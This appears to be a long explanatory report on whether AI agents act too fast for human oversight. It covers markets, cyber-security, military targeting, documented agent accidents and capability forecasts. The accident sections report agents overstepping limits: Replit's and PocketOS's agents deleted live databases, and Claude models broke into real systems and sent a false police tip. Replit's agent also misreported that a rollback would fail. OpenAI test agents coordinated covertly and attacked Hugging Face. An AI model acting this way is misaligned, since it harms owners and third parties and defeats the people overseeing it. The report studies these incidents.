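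But models can behave alike without watching one another, because they reason in similar ways. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading situations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They removed the part of each decision that a model's response to mispricing could explain, and compared what remained. The remaining parts were more alike in more capable pairs of models, whether or not the same company had made both. The trend is tentative because the study included only seven models.

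The similarity matters because independent errors tend to cancel out while shared ones don't. If *σ*<sup>2</sup> is the variance of one model's leftover behaviour and *ρ* the average correlation between models, the variance of the average across *N* models is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*<sup>2</sup>/*N* + *ρσ*<sup>2</sup>

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, one model had a variance of 0.021, and no number of models could bring the variance of their average below 0.010. If the models had been independent, averaging 100 of them would have reduced it to about 0.0002. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) mentions a similar result from prediction markets, in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

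Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market for a single asset whose true value changed twice. When the models received accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as the models' share of the market grew. In another version, every model read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When models did all the trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, though it never got the direction wrong when the comments were neutral.

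The test was harsh because no comment disagreed, the comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, and each market contained only one kind of model. The test partly measured how readily models obey planted text, as in prompt injection. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that prompts can also steady a simulated market, so a bank could use the same obedience as a safeguard. In its *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements is working with the Bank of England and the German Bundesbank to study language models that manage portfolios in a simulated market.

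Today's language models are far too slow to take part in the sub-second jumps. In 2012, Johnson and colleagues mentioned a chip designed to prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds, and a language model needs thousands of times longer to write a single word. But it can choose the settings of a fast program or write a new one. A user could easily repeat the fund company's 2010 omission in a request to an agent, such as "Sell these today, and keep to 9% of the volume." People could just as easily leave an agent's messages unread, as happened with the emails at Knight.

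The safeguards used in trading transfer less well to language-model agents. An exchange receives every order, can halt all trading at once and can cancel trades afterwards. An agent that sends emails, edits databases and buys supplies works through many separate companies, and none of them can stop what it does through the others.

### The race to repair software

In cyber-security, releasing a patch can start a race between attackers and defenders. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Defenders have often been slow to install patches even when they had time. The WannaCry worm spread around the world in May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

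Attackers now leave defenders less time to respond. On 21 October 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

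So attackers needed at most five days. If a company installs patches once a month, a new patch waits 15 days on average, and only about one in six such companies would have installed this one within five days. A company that patched every night would easily have been in time.

Patching every night has its own danger, because a faulty patch can also do damage at machine speed. Breeden gives the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Testing each patch for a week would prevent most such accidents but would have left a website exposed to the PHP attacks.

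Models are also getting much better at breaking into computer networks. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network without human help in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

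The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off and no defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so the test doesn't show how they would do against a company whose staff and software were trying to stop them. Customers can't simply switch off these models' safeguards, but Breeden warned that freely available models, whose safeguards people can break, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the lag holds, attackers could have comparable tools by about the summer of 2027.

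Defenders can respond by using the same models first. A developer can search a program for flaws before releasing it, while an attacker has to wait for the release. Researchers found the two flaws by looking for them with AI, and a single fix in PHP can protect every site that installs it. Over several years, finding and fixing flaws this way could leave fewer for anyone to find.

In the short run, it creates a queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. Breeden said that AI was uncovering many flaws to patch, both at software companies and at large British financial institutions. A model may find a flaw in an hour, but people still have to confirm it, test the repair and decide when to interrupt a hospital's or a bank's computers to install it. Limited review capacity slows software teams in the same way, but here attackers are also looking for the flaws. Agents could do more of the testing and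 installing, but then a bad repair would also spread faster.

The agents in these cases are language models, so the cases show directly that language models can find flaws, without an analogy to older software. It's less clear what they imply for agents doing ordinary work, which don't usually face an opponent. Restricting access to a PHP site was something like a trading halt, but each owner had to decide on it alone.

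People may also fail to recognise an attack that is already visible. War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, points out that OpenAI could have seen unauthorised messages between its test agents from May 2026, but understood what they meant only after a security alert in July. Faster software would not have shortened that delay.

### Language models in military planning

Armed forces use language models mainly to search and summarise intelligence, draft plans and operate other software. In 2023, the software company Palantir published a sales demonstration of how this could work. An operator asked in ordinary language about enemy activity and sent a drone to look more closely. The drone found a tank, and the system proposed three ways to attack it, which the operator passed to a commander. Technically, this is much like the refund to Maria Lopez, with a person approving the important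 steps.

The language model is usually only one part of such a system. Other AI models pick out vehicles in images or rank people by how closely their data resemble those of known fighters. Together, these models shorten the "kill chain", the military term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, describes kill chains shrinking from hours to minutes or even seconds.

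Few figures have been published. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, Georgetown University, 2024) describes a US Army corps that used Maven, a system for combining military data, in exercises. About 20 people could do targeting work that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The most detailed claims about a real war come from +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system, called Lavender, that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence. Nothing in the officers' account suggests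 that Lavender was a language model.

At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it would take over 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. An army that wants to use such a long list soon must find many more reviewers, check only some of the names, or spend very little time on each one.

### The case for speed in war

The military case for speed is strongest in defence. A ship may have less than a minute to shoot down an incoming missile, so navies have long had guns and missiles that can fire without human approval of each shot once a crew has switched on automatic mode. The target is also usually easier to identify than a person in a city, because few harmless things fly low and fast towards a warship.

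During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one US aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews could have held fire, but they had very little time, and the system had identified the aircraft as enemy missiles.

The argument for deciding quickly in attack is that a mobile rocket launcher may fire and leave within minutes, so people can die if the decision to strike it is slow. An army that decides more slowly than its enemy may also lose, which was General O'Shaughnessy's reason for putting people on the loop. Faster software could also give staff more time to check for civilians, but commanders could instead use the time saved to attack more targets, as the Gaza officers described.

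### The "flash war" argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, took the 2010 crash as a warning about war. In *Army of None* (2018), he argued that rival armed forces might let their machines respond to each other without waiting for people. Because armies keep their machines' rules secret, neither side could test how the two systems would interact. In a "flash war", as Scharre called it, a small incident such as a drone firing a warning shot could set off a series of responses and become serious fighting before a political leader had heard of it.

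Scharre's most important point is that war has no equivalent to the safeguards used in the markets in 2010, when one exchange stopped trading for five seconds and exchanges later cancelled the worst trades. In a war between two countries, nobody can stop both sides at once or undo an explosion. Each side would hesitate to pause alone, for fear that the other would keep going.

No flash war has happened, and a large one seems less likely than a market crash. Ships and troops take hours or days to move, so people often have time between rounds of fighting. Governments can also keep decisions about major attacks away from machines. A flash war is more plausible with cyber-attacks or groups of drones that are already close together, where an exchange could take seconds. Language models are too slow for the fastest of these exchanges, but they could speed up the steps that have so far given leaders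 time, such as interpreting an incident and preparing options.

### When approval becomes a formality

Critics argue that keeping a person in the loop can provide little real oversight. The Financial Times column warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it, because people may rely on a check that isn't there. It describes a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. It also mentions the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

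Twenty seconds may be enough for an officer who has studied a building for days and only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It is too short for someone who has just received a name and a score and has to decide whether the score is right. People in Yan's experiment also decided within seconds, and they often let an agent go too far even with everyday actions.

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according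 to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

The same month, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

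These are real steps, but an officer who approves each name after 20 seconds would satisfy Bessent's version. A useful rule would also have to cover how much time and information the officer gets, and whether commanders accept a refusal. Rules that cover only fully autonomous weapons would leave out software that recommends targets for a person to approve.

A company that uses office agents can learn from comparing the number of targets on the list with the time available to review them, since a manager with 400 refunds to approve before lunch faces the same choice. Most of the other pressures are much weaker in an office, where the manager isn't under fire, can usually wait until the afternoon, and can ask the bank to return a mistaken payment.

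## Did speed cause the known accidents with language-model agents?

Speed was rarely the main cause. Of six documented accidents since July 2025, the two fastest were deletions of company databases, and both would probably have happened with a slower agent. In three others, people had days or months to step in, but nobody was looking or nobody understood what they saw. It is unclear whether an agent caused the sixth, an outage at Amazon.

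Harm is too fast to stop if someone who was watching and understood what was happening still couldn't have acted in time. It is unobserved if there was enough time to act but nobody was watching or nobody recognised the problem. Slowing the agent may help when harm is too fast to stop, but it does little for unobserved harm.

| Case | Task | Time until harm | When people noticed | When it stopped | Undone? |
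|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Build an app, then change nothing | Probably seconds | When the user came back | Already over | Yes |
| Anthropic security test, January 2026 | Attack a simulated network | Unclear | At least 6 months later | Already over | No |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably within minutes | After nearly 6 hours | Service restored |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine job on a test system | 9 seconds | Within a day | Already over | Largely, after a 30-hour outage |
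| OpenAI security test, July 2026 | Solve security exercises alone | About 2½ days | After a security alert in July | Faded from 12 July | No |
| Philadelphia police tip, July 2026 | Make up and carry out tasks on random web pages | None, thanks to a spam filter | 72 days later | The day Anthropic found it | Not needed |

### Two deleted databases

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin had spent nine days using it to make an app for a database of business contacts. He told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing, and returned to find that it had erased the database, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a repost of a magazine article. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show him every proposed change before making it.

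The deletion probably took seconds, but Lemkin was away and had no particular reason to watch because he had ordered a freeze. An hour's delay before the deletion would have helped only if he had looked within that hour.

The agent's access to the live database is a better explanation. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and no software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible". According to Fortune (2025), the company then began automatically separating the development database from the live one and added a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them.

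The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He believed it, although The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the feature. The rollback did work, and Lemkin recovered the data, but he had relied on the agent that caused the damage to tell him whether it was reversible.

The comparable case from 2026 did more damage. On 24 April, an agent in the coding program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. Without asking for help, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, according to the AI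 Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026).

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the startup's founder, Crane, writes that a single call to Railway deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's software had not asked for confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the agent's access token, a kind of digital key, worked outside the test system.

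Nine seconds is too short for most people to notice a command, understand it and cancel it, so this is the clearest case of harm that was too fast to stop. But the deletion was fast because of how Railway's software worked. An engineer who sent the same command would have had no more time to cancel it, and a slower agent would have done the same damage once it sent the command.

A delay between the command and the loss would have helped. If Railway had kept deleted volumes for a day, for example, Crane could have restored this one. A token that worked only on the test system would have prevented the deletion, and a separate backup would have shortened the outage. A confirmation prompt might have helped less, since testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

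Speed did matter in a less obvious way, because the agent guessed and so avoided the delay of asking someone. An engineer who found that a key didn't match might have asked a colleague, who might have known what was on the volume.

PocketOS was down for 30 hours and had to rebuild some of its records by hand. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion of Crane's post. If that is right, much of the outage may have passed before PocketOS reached someone who could help.

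Both agents later wrote what looked like confessions. Replit's described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked", while the one at PocketOS listed the safety rules it had broken. These accounts are poor evidence of the cause, and logs of the commands and permissions are more reliable. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and these were written after the event in response to angry questions. Replit's agent had also just been wrong about the rollback.

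### Amazon's outage and its sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, then asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting about recent failures. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

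The briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning they affected many systems or customers. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

Amazon played down the connection. It blamed the six-hour outage on "a software code deployment", which could mean code written by people or by AI, and said the review of the site's availability was part of normal business. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer acted on inaccurate information, not because AI-generated code was faulty. The new rule suggests that managers saw AI-assisted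 changes as a risk, but it doesn't show that an agent caused the outage.

Customers who can't pay complain quickly, so people probably knew almost at once that something was wrong, as at Knight Capital, and needed the rest of the time to find and repair it. An agent that wrote the same code more slowly would have caused the same outage, unless somebody had used the extra time to check the code.

There is some evidence that the pace of changes mattered. OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposted an account of the memo, quotes Treadwell as writing that AI tools were "supplementing or accelerating production change instructions, leading to unsafe practices". He also promised "controlled friction" for the most important parts of the shop. If the quotation is accurate, an Amazon executive partly blamed acceleration for the problem. The sign-off rule slows changes down by design, but it will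 catch mistakes only if senior engineers have time to read what they approve.

Amazon's cloud computing business had a clearer accident with an AI tool. eWeek's *Amazon's AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* reports a 13-hour outage in December 2025, after Amazon's coding tool Kiro deleted and recreated an entire environment. According to OKX, Amazon blamed "user error, not AI", and then required a second person to review all access to live systems. The user and the AI could both have been at fault, if a user gave the tool too much access and the tool then did its job in a destructive way. Excessive permission again seems a better explanation than speed.

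### Harm that nobody was watching for

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The message began, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed that the writer had seen someone matching the description nearby. The web page had not described a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

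Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that they did not rule out sending forms. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

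According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and stopped the testing process. It told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police had not known about the tip and called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

The tip did no known harm because the website's email system flagged it as spam, so investigators never saw it. Police policy is also to assess a tip before acting on it, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*. Anthropic had no part in the spam filtering or the police policy.

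Sending a form takes a moment, so nobody could have interrupted it. But an investigator would probably have needed hours or days to read the tip and act on it, and anyone at Anthropic who had noticed the tip that night could have warned the police the next morning. Even if the model had spent a week filling in the form, Anthropic would have found out too late. The causes were a gap in the instructions, access to the live internet and a lack of monitoring.

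Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases and reports that all found so far had minimal effects. In one evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form. Again, a slower model would have sent the same forms.

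Another Anthropic case went unnoticed for much longer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

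Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber-security evaluations the same day. In terms of Wiener's condition, noticing took months, but deciding and stopping took less than a day. The review began in the same week that OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and that disclosure may have prompted it.

Software might have detected the unsafe actions sooner. Anthropic tested new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe web actions on the cases in its October report, and the tools blocked every one, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how well the tools would handle new ones, but it does suggest that an automatic check could have kept up with the models.

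### Hundreds of agents at once

In OpenAI's case, the number of agents mattered more than the speed of any one of them. On 8 July 2026, the company started a security evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The figures and date come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

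| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8, evening | An agent posts the first message; over 50 agents join within a few hours |
| 10 | Agents start to look for a way into Hugging Face |
| 11 | The attack grows quickly and involves about 700 agents by the afternoon |
| 12, morning | Many of the agents' runs have ended, and the attack fades |
| 13 | Activity on the message board drops sharply towards the end of the day |

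The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly ten a minute. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would have taken more than 580 hours, so no one person could have followed the discussion as it happened. But a person needed to read only one message to see that supposedly isolated agents were in contact, and more than two days passed between the first message and the main attack.

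OpenAI could also have recognised the general problem from the unauthorised messages visible since May, but it didn't until the July alert, so most of the harm went unobserved.

Slower agents might still have helped here. At a tenth of the speed, two and a half days would have become 25, and the alert might have come before the worst of the attack. Using fewer agents would probably have helped too, because the investigators found that the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Neither change would have removed the need to follow up the messages in May.

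### What the published cases leave out

People are more likely to publicly report accidents that are fast and easy to describe. A database that disappears in nine seconds makes a good headline, and ChatAI reports that Crane's post received 4.5 million views. An agent that slowly fills a customer list with wrong addresses may go unnoticed, and so unreported, for a year. Customers' accounts therefore probably overstate the share of accidents that are too fast to stop.

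Companies that search their records find a different kind of accident. The Philadelphia tip became public because Anthropic read its transcripts and disclosed what it found. A company that never searches will appear to have a better record, so a larger number of disclosures doesn't show that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than others. An expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that US officials said on 9 October that AI companies must now notify the parties affected by such incidents. This requirement may make future records more complete.

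Even a careful search can miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents, but it had overlooked a set of tests with internet access that contained the January incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no more incidents of similar or greater severity. The less serious actions in the October report came out later.

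Those numbers are unusual, because most accident reports don't include how often agents did the same kind of work safely, which is needed to calculate an accident rate. Even the rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a poor guide to the risk in ordinary use, since most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach a real organisation. Three of the six cases in the table also come from tests, some of which ran without the safeguards that customers get.

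The reported facts can also change. In late July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's account that a single agent had broken into Hugging Face. A month later, the independent investigators put the number of agents at about 700. They had spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts the company supplied. War on the Rocks notes that OpenAI also defined the period they examined.

Incident databases are only as reliable as the accounts they copy, and several entries about the same event may all depend on one post by an angry witness. The AI Incident Database's report dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25, 2026", but that day was a Saturday, and Crane's post from the 25th says the deletion happened "yesterday". The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is AI-generated.

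These cases show that an agent with too much access can destroy a database and that a company can overlook its own models' actions for months. Like the user reports of mishandled files, they don't show how often people catch an agent in time.

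## How much faster will agents get, and what could slow them?

Over the next year, reviewers will probably face many more agents working on longer jobs, rather than agents that each act much faster. The length of task that models can complete is growing about tenfold a year, and the computing capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Physical work and the difficulty of checking results still slow agents down. There is less evidence that cost, liability, regulation or distrust slows them.

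### Longer tasks are not faster tasks

METR tracks progress with the time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a task's length is the average time taken by the skilled people who complete it. METR gives the same tasks to a model, fits a curve relating its success rate to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

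*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that models' time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

A longer horizon doesn't make an agent faster. Suppose one agent takes one minute to do tasks that take a person ten minutes, and another takes nine hours to do tasks that take a person 27 hours. The second agent's horizon is 162 times as long, but it works at three times human speed, while the first works at ten times. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. It doesn't publish exact times, which vary with the setup.

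With a longer horizon, more work arrives for review at once. A user has far more to check after 27 hours' worth of work than after ten minutes' worth, and about half of the attempts at tasks that long fail. Failures are concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks near its horizon of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. This pattern would help a user who knew in advance which tasks were which.

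The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the same tenfold increase was much easier for models from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours.

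Models are also weaker where success is hard to score. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This fits with Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models more easily because software can check the answers.

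### What happens on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two to four hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. Much of that gap may arise because METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, so they take longer than a company's own staff would.

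The growth rate looks similar, though. In both March and October, doubling the length of a task cut the success rate by about ten percentage points. Between those months, the success rate at a given length rose by 22 or 23 points, equivalent to a little over two doublings of task length in seven months. By this rough calculation, the doubling time is just over three months.

Agents look less capable when users need reliable results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. Naam's findings and METR's trend can both be right if agents are improving at hard tasks while still failing unpredictably at easy ones. In that case, people will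 delegate longer tasks but still need to check the short ones.

### Room for more agents

Epoch AI estimates that the number of agent requests all the AI chips sold so far could serve at once grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing power grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Agents benefit especially from the larger memories and faster connections of newer chips because they reread long records of their earlier steps.

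The estimate covers how many agents could run, not how many do or how fast each one works. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the year's growth factor. When Epoch AI checked one AI model on one chip, the output was about half what it had predicted. Growth will probably slow, because Epoch AI's projections have the next change of chip generation multiplying capacity per chip by about 2.2, compared with eight for the last one.

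*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects how many of today's best agents could run on the chips made through 2027. Working nonstop, those agents would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent working nonstop supplies about four times the hours of a full-time employee, so the upper estimate is about 170 million agents, or fewer than two for each of the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

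People use agents unevenly, which averages don't show. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, while one at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Reviewers will run into trouble first where use is heaviest.

Actual use is also growing quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, agents account for about five times as many tokens as people do, according to Inc. Russia. Agents' token volume has risen 14-fold since February 2026, compared with 2.8-fold for people. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens are text the model has already processed and is rereading, so the number of actions agents take has probably grown more slowly than their token volume.

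### Writing speed and reading speed

Adults read ordinary English at roughly 240 words a minute. A model that writes 60 tokens a second, a moderate speed for current models, produces about 2,700 words a minute, so about 11 people would have to read continuously to keep up with it. Code takes longer to read, so keeping up with it would take more people.

Agents spend part of their time waiting for tools. NVIDIA describes a benchmark for agent hardware that assumes a median wait of one second per tool call. If a typical step also involves writing 300 tokens, which takes five seconds, the agent takes ten actions a minute. Doubling the writing speed would raise that to about 17, and instant writing would raise it to only 60 unless the tools got faster too.

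A reviewer rarely needs to read everything an agent writes. The comparison rules out overseeing an agent by reading along, but it gives little evidence about whether someone can check the few actions that matter.

### A projection for one reviewer

Suppose a company has one reviewer for every four agents. Each agent is active for two hours a day and takes ten actions a minute, so the four take 4,800 actions a day. If 4% of these need a person's approval, the reviewer gets 192 requests. At two minutes each, the reviewer could handle 240 in an eight-hour day, so they are working at 80% of capacity.

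The number of requests a year later is

4,800 × *g* × *v* × *s*

where *g* is the growth in agents per reviewer, *v* the growth in actions per agent, and *s* the share of actions that need approval. All the values below are assumptions:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*, growth in agents per reviewer | 1.5 | 3 | 4.6 |
| *v*, growth in actions per agent | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| *s*, share needing approval | 0.8% | 4% | 20% |
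| **Requests per day** | **58** | **720** | **6,624** |

The high value of *g* applies if the company's agents grow at the rate Epoch AI estimates for capacity and the company hires no more reviewers. The middle value applies if growth slows somewhat. The lowest share is the proportion of actions in Anthropic's usage data that looked irreversible, and the highest might suit agents that handle payments all day.

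The range is so wide that the total is nearly useless as a prediction. It is more informative to start from the middle case and change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Requests per day |
|---|---|
| None | 720 |
| Agents per reviewer grow 1.5 or 4.6 times | 360 or 1,104 |
| Actions per agent grow 1 or 1.5 times | 576 or 864 |
| 0.8% or 20% of actions need approval | 144 or 3,600 |

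The share that needs approval matters most by far, and it is the only one of the three changes that brings the load below 240. A company chooses that share, at least in part, by deciding what its agents may do and which actions it can undo. The result assumes that a check still takes two minutes, which may be too little if the agents do longer, more complicated jobs.

### The case for rapid acceleration

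Some forecasters expect a much larger change, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), or an intelligence explosion if it runs fast enough. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how a company hands more of its research to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner and takes on even more of the work. Each round leaves less time to verify that the new model is safe before it helps build the next one.

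In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought make the broadest version of this argument. They argue that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, because AI research labour can grow far faster than the number of human scientists. Governments and other institutions wouldn't speed up to match. If events moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours instead of 13 days.

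The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set dates for the idea in its scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025). It later pushed those dates back, then moved them earlier again after METR's investigation of Anthropic. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, now says the intelligence explosion seems likely to happen "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

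The best evidence for this view is METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic doubled. The Indian Express reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic withheld the details of that analysis.

Commentators who take the danger seriously disagree about when AI might be able to fully automate AI research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others now treat it as the expected outcome.

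Naam disputes the strength of the loop. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but helps less and less with the hardest ones. If AI research depends on a few hard ideas, millions of agents may mostly run out of useful things to try. Naam acknowledges that the evidence on large groups of agents is still thin. Many observers, though, credit one such group with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

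### The case for slow diffusion

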